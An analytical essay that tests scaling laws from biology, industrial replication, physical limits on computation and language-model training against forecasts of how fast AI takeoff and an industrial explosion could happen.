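In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle put organisms and machines on the same graph. The machines are self-replicators, meaning machines or whole factories that build copies of themselves. The graph covers 126 species and 9 actual or proposed machines, across nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, and the line through it is

t = 1.78 × 10^7 · M^(1/4)

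where t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. On this line, a one-kilogram replicator needs about 200 days to copy itself, and one 10,000 times as heavy needs ten times as long.

The quarter power follows from Kleiber's exponent. Suppose an organism takes in energy in proportion to M^(3/4), and every kilogram of new organism takes the same amount of energy to build. The time it needs to build its own mass is then proportional to M/M^(3/4), which is M^(1/4). More generally, an intake exponent of b gives a replication exponent of 1 − b, so any doubt about the intake exponent also applies to the replication exponent. A single line through bacteria and mammals also obscures the reversal that DeLong and colleagues found, in which larger bacteria grow faster than smaller ones.

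The line still describes living things fairly well, if roughly. It gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10^-15 kilograms, while *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the fastest bacterial replication at about 500 seconds, or eight minutes. For a fruit fly, which weighs about a milligram, the line gives 6.5 days, and the actual time from egg to adult is seven days in warm conditions.

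### Checking the machines against the line

Freitas and Merkle write that three proposed machines lie close to the line: a lunar factory NASA proposed in the early 1980s, a space probe Freitas designed, and small machines called auxons. The table compares their proposed replication times with those the formula predicts. It also includes solid printers, which build objects layer by layer.

| Machine | Mass | Time from the formula | Proposed time | Difference |
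|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxon | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months | 3 times faster |
| Solid printer | 200–500 kg | 2.1–2.7 years | 1–3 months | 8 to 32 times faster |
| Lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year | 10 times faster |
| Space probe | 443 tonnes | 14.5 years | 53.7 years | 3.7 times slower |

The lunar factory falls below the line and the probe falls above it. Relative to the line, they differ by a factor of about 37, so calling them close to the line is generous. A tenfold error looks small on a graph whose vertical axis runs from minutes to decades, but it is the difference between a factory that doubles every year and one that doubles every decade. Freitas and Merkle describe the solid printers as about one order of magnitude below the line, and the lunar factory is just as far below it.

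Some other machines on the graph are much further from matching organisms of their size. Freitas and Merkle's own design for a molecular assembler, a microscopic machine that would build things from individual molecules, would have to work at least 1,000 times faster to match them.

Nearly all of these machines are proposals. The lunar factory's replication time is based on its designers' assumptions about mining, power and the supply of parts, and nobody has observed such a factory copying itself. Freitas worked on both the factory and the probe, so the 37-fold gap doesn't come from two separate groups of engineers. Even if every proposal had fallen exactly on the line, that would have shown only that engineers' assumptions happened to agree with biology.

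Freitas and Merkle use the line to explain why nobody has built a commercial self-replicator. A factory that takes between a month and a year to copy itself would need roughly 2 to 20 years to complete the 20 doublings in a millionfold expansion, and few investors would wait that long for a factory that might be obsolete by then. A hypothetical nanotechnological replicator that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would avoid the problem. Freitas and Merkle say its millionfold expansion would take about two and a half days, but 20 doublings of 1,000 seconds take less than six hours.

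### Why machines might follow a one-third power

There is a good argument that machines shouldn't follow the quarter-power law. If you double every dimension of a robot arm, it moves at the same speed but has twice as far to reach, so each operation takes twice as long. Its mass increases eightfold, so time grows as the cube root of mass.

Merkle's design for a nanofactory gives the same result. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the factory as a cube that receives parts from four cubes half its size, each of which receives parts from four smaller cubes, and so on. Adding a stage at the top multiplies the system's mass by eight but its output by only four, so the system takes twice as long to produce its own mass. J. Storrs Hall proved that this holds for any factory of this kind in which every stage is a scale model of the next. Finished parts leave each stage through an opening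 whose area grows as M^(2/3), so output does too, and the time a factory of mass M takes to produce its own mass grows as M^(1/3). Much the same geometry led Rubner to an exponent of 2/3 for dogs.

Over a millionfold range of mass, replication time rises about 32-fold if the exponent is 1/4 and 100-fold if it is 1/3. The gap between the two predictions is far larger over the whole graph. Extrapolating from a bacterium that copies itself in 53 minutes to a 100-tonne factory gives a replication time of 10 years with an exponent of 1/4 and about 465 years with an exponent of 1/3.

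Hall also found a way for a factory to achieve quarter-power scaling. In a design where each internal pipe splits in two at every stage, each new pipe would have 2^(−1/3) times the length and 2^(−1/2) times the radius of the one before it. West, Brown and Enquist derived the same ratios for large blood vessels. Hall cautioned that nobody knew whether real assembly machinery could work this way. If it could, engineers would choose the exponent, so forecasters couldn't infer it from data on animals.

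### How fast factories could copy themselves

A bigger difficulty is deciding what mass to put into the formula. Hadshar and Davidson point out in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* that a single robot probably couldn't copy itself. The replicator would be a whole set of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. If such a system weighed a billion tonnes, far less than everything people have built, the formula would give a replication time of about 560 years. The real economy doubles its physical output every few decades, even though its human workers can't be manufactured. An industrial system adds one factory at a time and puts each to work immediately, so its total mass is a very poor guide to how fast it can grow.

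Hadshar and Davidson base their estimate for the first robot factories on economic value rather than mass. They assume that AI can control machines as well as people control their own bodies, and calculate how long today's equipment would take to produce as much value as it is worth. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about half as much value as its physical capital was worth, which implies a doubling time of about two years. They expect better management by AI to shorten this by a factor of two to four, and other costs to lengthen it somewhat.

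Their second method estimates a robot's payback time. A $100,000 humanoid that did six times the work of a $40,000-a-year labourer would pay for itself in five months. That price assumes existing factory space, but a fast-growing robot population would need new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour then lowers it to about one year. The estimate in their main text is roughly a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years", so the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

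In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gets a similar answer from much better data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these, Binder calculated how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would also bring the doubling time closer to two years. The calculation assumes no new technology and doesn't rely on data about animals.

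These figures describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. Binder finds that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double once and two more to double again. It is also unclear whether anyone would build such an economy. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

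Current robot production is a useful check because people have counted the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every 6 months and robotic arm production every 8 years. Humanoid production has grown faster because it started from almost zero, while factories have been buying arms in large numbers since the 1990s; body size has nothing to do with the difference. The time needed to build new factories limits any sudden increase. The fastest in China take six to nine months to build, and most Western ones take two years or more. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, so their figures are a baseline for Hadshar and Davidson's estimate rather than a test of it.

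### What fast-breeding animals show

Hadshar and Davidson use biology to estimate how short robot doubling times could become once technology has improved. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to bootstrap a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, and because a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, their numbers can double in about a day even though each fly takes a week to mature. Rats are stronger and cleverer, and can double in about six weeks. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on the speed of robot doublings.

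Animals can't supply an upper bound on replication speed, as one commenter on the note objected. Evolution need not have produced the fastest possible replicator. A fly shows that one kind of system can double in a day, but it doesn't show whether other systems could be faster or whether a robot factory could match it.

The biological figures do help to constrain another of their calculations. Hadshar and Davidson extrapolate industrial learning curves from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far to the 100 trillion that sunlight could power, an increase of nine orders of magnitude. Depending on the curve, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is absurd for anything that has to move matter, but nothing in the learning curve rules it out.

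A more damaging objection to the animal comparison concerns food. A fly larva eats amino acids and sugars that other organisms have already made, whereas a factory has to start from rock. The time a replicator needs to build its own mass is roughly

t = (energy needed per kilogram) / (power used per kilogram)

Replication time can be estimated by dividing the energy needed to build a copy by the power available, and total mass cancels out if both are given per kilogram. One commenter estimated that industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to build and has 1 to 10 watts per kilogram available, which gives a replication time of four months to three years. Building an animal from ready-made food might take only about 1 megajoule per kilogram, so at the same power it would take a hundredth of the time. The replication law works for organisms only to the extent that the energy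 needed per kilogram is similar for all of them and power per kilogram falls as M^(−1/4), and neither condition applies to a steelworks.

The same commenter doubted that small machines would keep their advantage. A microbe floating in water can absorb material and shed heat through its whole surface, but microscopic machines in a pile block one another, so the pile has the effective surface of one large object. A large factory, by contrast, can spread out flat. On this view, the layout of the whole system matters more than the size of the replicating unit.

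Plants and algae partly answer the objection about food, since they build themselves from air, water and sunlight. The fastest algae double every couple of hours. But *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from a series by Binder, notes that algae can't generate electricity, form stable large structures or send energy over long distances, so they couldn't power an economy.

The energy payback time, which is how long a solar panel must run to generate the energy used to make it, is a better guide. An economy that depends on such panels can't grow faster than they can replace themselves. Today the payback time is about a year. Binder designed a much lighter system of thin plastic panels, batteries and power lines, built to last one year instead of 25. With power sent 1,000 kilometres, its payback time would be about 10 days. If nothing else held up growth, the system could double in a week.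 Including the factories that make the parts raises the doubling time to 13 days, and including the delays in building them raises it to 16.

Some of this technology, such as the solar cells, isn't yet in production at scale. The result is only a limit for one sector, and Binder thinks that robots and chips could be slower because of their long supply chains. Still, it is much stronger evidence than the rats, because you can check inputs such as the thickness of a panel or the energy needed to make aluminium, and see how the answer changes. At 3,000 kilometres, for example, the payback time rises from about 10 days to 28.

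### Copying factories and improving software

If each robot factory builds an exact copy of itself, the number of robot factories doubles. This requires no new ideas, and repeating it gives exponential growth. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses the view that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Growth through exact copying is one reason to take that view seriously.

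Software is different because copying it takes almost no time or resources and doesn't make it any better. Takeoff speed depends on how much research it takes to produce a better model, which we can't learn from the replication time of a rat or a steelworks. The slow replication of factories is therefore poor evidence that software will improve slowly. Hadshar and Davidson expect software to improve first and faster. They put the doubling time at a year or less for the efficiency of AI algorithms and at one to four years for robot technology.

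Replication times matter for the hardware that AI runs on. AI developers can currently expand faster than industry as a whole because they buy chips, buildings and electricity that would otherwise go to others. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware and rising investment together multiply AI's computing power by about 3.75 a year. AI developers can't keep expanding faster than industry once AI takes up a large share of what industry makes. If software research still needed more computing power at that point, its pace would depend partly on how fast chip factories and power stations could multiply.

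Chips are the least certain part of that estimate. In the comments on Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that advanced chip production could become the main bottleneck, perhaps after several doublings, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up too little of the economy's capital to hold it back, and that increasing the sector's production can make up for its longer lead times, but he added that he hadn't investigated the question in detail. Chips could still be a bottleneck despite their small share of capital, because a shortage of even a cheap part can limit production across the economy if the part can't be made quickly.

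## Physical limits on bodies, brains and computers

No computer can improve forever, and many people take this as a reason to expect a slow takeoff. How strong a reason it is depends partly on where the limit comes from. Some limits follow from physical law and apply to any possible machine, such as the rule that no signal can travel faster than light. Others apply only to one design. A propeller plane can't fly level faster than sound, but a jet can. People also estimate limits by fitting a curve to measurements and extending it until something seems to go wrong, and these estimates are only as reliable as the curve is beyond the data.

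### A maximum size for animals

Kolokotrones and colleagues fitted a curve to mammals' energy use on which the local exponent rises with body mass. While the exponent is below 1, a larger mammal needs less energy per gram than a smaller one. Above 1, adding 10% to an animal's mass raises its energy use by more than 10%, and they suggest that animals might stop getting larger where the exponent reaches 1. They put that point at about 100 tonnes, roughly the weight of a blue whale, which biologists believe is the largest animal ever to have lived.

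Setting the local exponent to 1 gives

b1 + 2·b2·log10 M = 1, so log10 M = (1 − b1) / (2·b2)

with M in grams. Kolokotrones and colleagues published coefficients for two versions of the curve, one of which also allows for body temperature.

| Version | Species | b1 | b2 | Mass at which the exponent is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without temperature | 636 | 0.5400 | 0.0322 | 14 tonnes |
| With temperature | 447 | 0.5371 | 0.0294 | 75 tonnes |

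The coefficients hardly differ between the two fits, but the limit changes by a factor of more than five. The suggested limit of 100 tonnes comes from the fit that includes temperature. The fit without temperature gives 14 tonnes, and a sperm whale can weigh three times that. The two fits also use different samples of species, so temperature may not fully explain the difference.

Statistical error matters even more. If we hold the slope fixed for a 500-gram mammal, where data are plentiful, and change b2 in the temperature version by one standard error (0.0057), the limit becomes about 11 tonnes with a stronger bend or about 1,300 tonnes with a weaker one. An estimate this uncertain could easily fall near the weight of a blue whale by chance.

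Reaching an exponent of 1 would not affect an animal dramatically either, because energy use per gram stops falling there and then rises only slowly as body mass increases. On the curve without temperature, a 48-tonne mammal would use the same energy per gram as a four-tonne elephant, a rate that elephants sustain without trouble. Between those two masses, energy use per gram on the curve varies by only about 2%.

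The choice of formula also determines whether a model predicts a size limit. In the vascular models, including the modified one that fits nearly as well as the quadratic, the exponent settles at a fixed value in very large animals. Kolokotrones and colleagues point out that metabolic rate then sets no maximum size unless you add another assumption, such as a minimum amount of energy that every cell needs. Two curves can therefore fit the same mammals almost equally well even though only one implies a maximum size. Anyone who fits a bending curve to AI progress to estimate where it will flatten faces the same problem.

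### What holds brains back

The case that brains are near a limit is better, because it is based on how neurons work. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes the trade-offs. A larger brain can hold more neurons, but signals have further to travel, and they take more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Signals travel faster along thicker axons, the fibres that carry them between neurons. But doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%, so doubling the speed takes about four times the energy. Human brains have little energy to spare, since they make up 2% of body weight but already use 20% of the body's energy at rest. Communication accounts for 80% of the cortex's energy use.

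The alternative is to pack smaller neurons closer together, but smaller neurons are noisier. Neurons produce signals by opening ion channels, tiny protein valves that heat alone can knock open or shut. A thick axon has so many channels that their errors average out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

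Most of these limits on brains depend on the properties of neurons. A computer has no ion channels, and it can draw as much power as its owner is willing to pay for. Signal delay affects computers too, but over much longer distances. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so crossing 10 centimetres of brain takes a millisecond. A signal in a wire, travelling at roughly half the speed of light, covers about 150 kilometres in that time. Computers also face a trade-off between noise and energy, but we can't work out the size of the smallest usable transistor from that of the smallest usable axon.

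Primates evolved a way around one of these limits, since their brains can be larger without having much larger neurons. According to Scientific American, a rodent brain with as many neurons as a 1.4-kilogram human brain would weigh about 45 kilograms. A biologist who had studied only rodents might have concluded that no animal our size could have as many neurons as we do.

Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead. But his prediction is about evolved brains. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert points out that evolution has to work with the parts it already has, while engineers can start again with a new design.

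### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

A limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961 applies to computers of any material. Erasing a bit means setting it to a known value, such as 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states of the memory become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to gain some, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum amount of heat is

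E = k·T·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (a unit that suits such tiny energies). One joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought uses this to estimate a limit for AI chips. An arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 per joule, so Forethought thinks conventional computing could still improve by a factor of three million.

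Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Forecasters therefore can't treat Landauer's limit as a limit on all computing, though it isn't clear that engineers can make a reversible computer practical.

### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Physical limits would matter most for takeoff if human brains were already close to them. In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell argues that they are. If the brain were a million times less energy-efficient than the practical limit, hardware could improve about a millionfold after AI reached human level. Cannell estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, and that an intelligence explosion could make it much faster. If the brain is near the limit, most of the possible improvement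 will already have happened by the time AI reaches human level, and takeoff should be slower.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a later essay by Cannell, argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit.

Cannell finds a much smaller gap between the brain's energy use and the physical minimum because he adds several energy requirements to Landauer's limit. At that limit, thermal noise flips a bit about half the time, so he allows up to one electronvolt for a reliable bit, around 50 times as much. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each using that energy to pass the bit along. He also assumes that synapses, the junctions between neurons, multiply signals in analogue form, which takes many charged particles to average out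 the noise. On these assumptions, the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its synapses need about the same. He estimates that the brain runs on about 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times the combined minimum.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, argues that physics requires none of these additions. A computer can recover part of the energy that holds a bit steady. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue either. DaemonicSigil calculates that the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's analogue version takes about 6,000.

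Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover energy, and agreed that he should have said so more carefully. Given that qualification, much of the disagreement is about which limit to compare the brain with. Cannell puts the brain at roughly 10^14 synaptic operations a second, so each one uses about 10^-13 joules. The 16 erasures in DaemonicSigil's figure use about 5 × 10^-20 joules, which is two million times less. A brain could therefore be a million times less efficient than physical law allows and still be within a factor of 50 of the best conventional design. But an AI that invents hardware isn't restricted to conventional designs.

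Cannell's limit for conventional wires is also doubtful. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest for the best technical arguments about his claims. One winner calculated how much information a 100-metre coaxial cable could theoretically carry with one watt of signal power. The cable would lose less than 0.06 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre as heat, while Cannell's theoretical minimum was about 10. If a cable on sale today could do this, Cannell's minimum isn't a law of physics. Such a cable wouldn't work inside a chip, though, and the winner attributes the higher losses in real chips to engineering constraints.

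Steven Byrnes, another winner, objected to modeling the wire as tiles. When the voltage at one end of a very short wire rises, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time, so the bit isn't copied from tile to tile. The organizer, who judged the contest as a layman and was initially sympathetic to Cannell, concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

Even if Cannell were right about the hardware, the effect on takeoff speed would be modest. He estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that someone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model in about a month for about $1 million. It would run as roughly 1,000 agents on about 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. He thinks the world could power billions of such agents, even with a limit on how efficient each one can be. Electricity is also cheap compared with labour. An AI that needed 1,000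 times the brain's power to do a person's work would use 10 kilowatts, which costs a dollar an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

*Brain Efficiency* also leaves out most of the software question, because it doesn't assess how well the methods people learn suit their tasks. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that evolution explored designs for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar ones, which AI researchers have since rediscovered. He concludes that a dramatically better design, if there is one, must be very hard to find. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth similarly observes in Scientific American that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, but their circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation share the same basic arrangement.

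This is decent evidence that the arrangement works well for brains made of neurons. It is weaker evidence about AI software, because all of these animals faced the limits of neurons. The researchers who rediscovered the designs weren't fully independent either, since many took the brain as their model. Cannell calls his software argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. He also uses it mainly to argue against a leap of many orders of magnitude within days, so it doesn't rule out a takeoff that lasts a year or two.

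### A limit too distant to matter

Dan Roberts's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* describes a limit that is much more secure than Cannell's but extremely high. A black hole forms when enough mass lies within a critical radius, which is proportional to the mass. The radius of a pile of identical computers grows only as the cube root of its mass, so a large enough pile would collapse into a black hole. Roberts used the size and weight of an Nvidia server with eight GPUs to calculate that this would happen at roughly 10^37 GPUs.

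OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10^4 GPUs. Reaching 10^37 would take about 110 doublings, or 55 years at one doubling every six months. Servers holding that many GPUs would weigh more than 100 million times as much as the Sun. Turning the whole Earth into such servers would produce fewer than 10^24 GPUs, so the planet's material would run out long before the servers were massive enough to risk collapsing into a black hole.

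Roberts concludes that physical limits probably don't matter in practice if you think of AI as a new technology, though they do if you imagine an infinitely powerful god. Money would run out long before AI reached those limits. If a training cluster costs $1 billion and each new one costs ten times as much as the last, the fifth successor would cost $100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year. This limits spending, but better chips and software would still allow capability to rise at the same cost.

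### How much better AI software could get

Software has no known equivalent of Landauer's limit, because nobody knows the minimum computation needed to learn what a person knows. Forethought nevertheless estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten trillion. Effective compute counts software improvements as extra hardware, so it doubles if a new training method halves the computation needed for a given level of performance.

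The estimate uses the human brain as a reference point. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations, and guessed that OpenAI would use 10^29 to train GPT-6. If each operation were equally useful in both, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person, so software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 12 for improvements on the brain, because people spend only a small fraction of their lives in focused study and could learn from much better material. Evolution also had to search blindly for designs that worked within the constraints of biology. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

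The ends of that range differ by a factor of 100 million. The starting figure for GPT-6 is also uncertain, because it dates from February 2025, before the model existed. With 10^27 operations instead of 10^29, the estimate would fall from 13 to 11 orders of magnitude. "Equally useful" is also hard to define, because a language model stores far more facts than any person but needs far more text to learn a language.

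The allowance for improving on the brain is mostly opinion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* explains that it came from asking people how software might surpass the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be. The paper calls such estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that a wider range would be fair, with more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

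Unlike Kleiber's exponent, the brain is useful evidence here whether or not AI shares its design, because it shows that at least one physical system can learn what a person learns with a certain amount of computation. That amount is uncertain. Cannell estimates the GPU equivalent at 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and the top of that range would reduce Forethought's first five orders of magnitude to three. Either way, the brain shows only that software could improve at least this much, so putting a ceiling on AI would require evidence that software couldn't improve much more.

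Forethought's claims about hardware are better supported. It cites an estimate that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient within the current paradigm. This is close to Cannell's view that GPUs in 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limits, so the large disagreement is again about designs that don't exist yet. Beyond the roughly six orders of magnitude from better chips, Forethought expects that making more chips could add five using solar power collected on Earth, and a further nine by capturing all the energy the Sun emits. With software included, the total is 24 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 33 with the Sun's whole output.

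### Why the height of the ceiling doesn't set the speed

A high physical limit doesn't imply a fast takeoff. Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation, for instance, could slow progress long before it reached any physical limit. A lower limit doesn't imply a slow takeoff either, unless it is very close to the starting point.

Logistic growth, the simplest S-shaped curve, shows why. Suppose capability x grows according to

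dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when the ceiling is far away. If capability starts at 1 and would double every three months without a ceiling, then after t years it is

x = K / (1 + (K − 1)·2^(−4t))

The table shows what happens with three different ceilings.

| Time | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
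| 2 years | 9.7 | 204 | 256 |
| 2.5 years | 9.9 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 5 years | 10.0 | 999 | 512,000 |

After a year, the systems with ceilings of 1,000 and 1 million differ by less than 2%, too little for any realistic measure of AI capability to detect. Knowing which ceiling is correct would give a forecaster no reason to change the forecast for that year.

If capability doubles every three months, it reaches half of the thousandfold ceiling after about 2.5 years and half of the millionfold ceiling after about five. Making the ceiling 1,000 times higher only doubles the time, because reaching half of a K-fold ceiling takes about log2 K doublings. Even half of Forethought's ten-trillion-fold ceiling for software would take just under 11 years. The time is proportional to the doubling time, so if capability doubled once a year instead, reaching half of the thousandfold ceiling would take ten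 years.

The ceiling of 10 does slow growth noticeably within the first year. The argument in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* depends on a ceiling about that close, and the essay concedes that a limit would come too late to help us if AI first had to use up the universe's resources. But even with a ceiling of 10, capability rises more than sixfold in a year. The total change would be smaller than with a higher ceiling, but most of it would still arrive quickly.

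If growth accelerates, the height of the ceiling matters even less for timing. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and each one after that takes 90% as long as the last. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, then take about 1.6 years, and the next ten take only about seven months.

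## Training experiments: scaling laws for AI models

Researchers have measured scaling laws on AI models directly, so forecasters don't have to rely on exponents from mammals or cities. These experiments are also much better controlled than the biological studies, because developers can train models that differ only in size, or only in how much text they train on, while biologists can't change an animal's body mass and keep everything else about it the same. If models differ only in size and the larger ones do better, size must be the reason. But these experiments measure how much models improve when developers scale up one way of building them, whereas takeoff speed depends on how quickly researchers find better ways.

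### The loss formula

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how to score these predictions with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You show the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". You do the same for every token in a sample of text that the model didn't train on, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

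Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The researchers fitted the losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss that comes from limited training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly. E is what remains, the loss of an ideal predictor.

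Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later fitted new coefficients to the same experiments in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Their coefficients predict a loss of about 1.97 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. E accounts for 1.82 of that, and the other two terms for about 0.08 each. Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations. If a developer divides this compute optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss above E is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.18, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

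### What the floor limits

E is a lower bound on the loss for one dataset. Someone who has written "I really like" might next write "chocolate" or "trains", and no amount of intelligence could tell you which. This uncertainty limits how well anyone can predict the text, but it doesn't limit the predictor's other abilities.

Getting close to the floor can also be extremely hard. A document might contain a number thousands of digits long, followed by its prime factors. The number determines its factors, so the floor for that part of the text is practically zero, but a model could reach it only by factoring the number.

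Researchers estimate E by extending the fitted curve to infinite model size and infinite data, much as Kolokotrones and colleagues extended a curve to estimate the size of the largest possible mammal. The original fit put E at 1.69 and the refit put it at 1.82. The loss of the 70-billion-parameter model described above exceeds E by 0.23 on the first fit and 0.16 on the second, so even on this one measure, the experiments give only a rough estimate of how much improvement is left.

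### How model size should grow with compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. It recommended training very large models on relatively little data. Its results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the number of tokens should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2.

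In 2020, the best model size was estimated to grow as about C^0.73, where C is compute, but by 2022 the estimate was C^0.50. If compute increases a millionfold, the best model becomes 24,000 times as large under the 2020 estimate and 1,000 times as large under the 2022 estimate.

Hoffmann's team tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about the same compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The result showed that the new advice was better, but it didn't explain what had gone wrong in 2020.

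Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, explained the discrepancy by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting one thing at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The 2020 paper gave an exponent of 0.88 before adjusting for batch size and 0.73 after, and Porian and colleagues started from 0.88.

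| Setup | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of training | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates the compute used by a large model by about 10% and by a very small one by about 90%. During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) gradually increases. In the 2020 setup, warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. A fixed batch size also left small models with only a few hundred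 adjustments. Learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction later in training, made little difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed it.

All three errors distorted the results most for the smallest models, which changed the slope of the fitted line. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows how much the slope can change just from how parameters are counted. The paper assumes the 2022 formula is true and simulates 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. It leaves out the embedding parameters, which translate tokens into numbers and make up much of a tiny model. The fitted exponent was close to 0.73. An experimenter who controls model size therefore still has to decide what to count and how every other setting should change with size, and a bad choice can produce a pattern that looks like a scaling law.

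The 2022 paper had an error too. It estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The last figure came from the loss formula, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. Their refit gave an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods.

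Rounding caused part of the problem. The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which overstates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting software also stopped too early because the researchers averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the exponent look far too certain. The published interval ran from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the researchers probably had fewer than 500. As with mammals, much of the dispute concerned the analysis of existing data.

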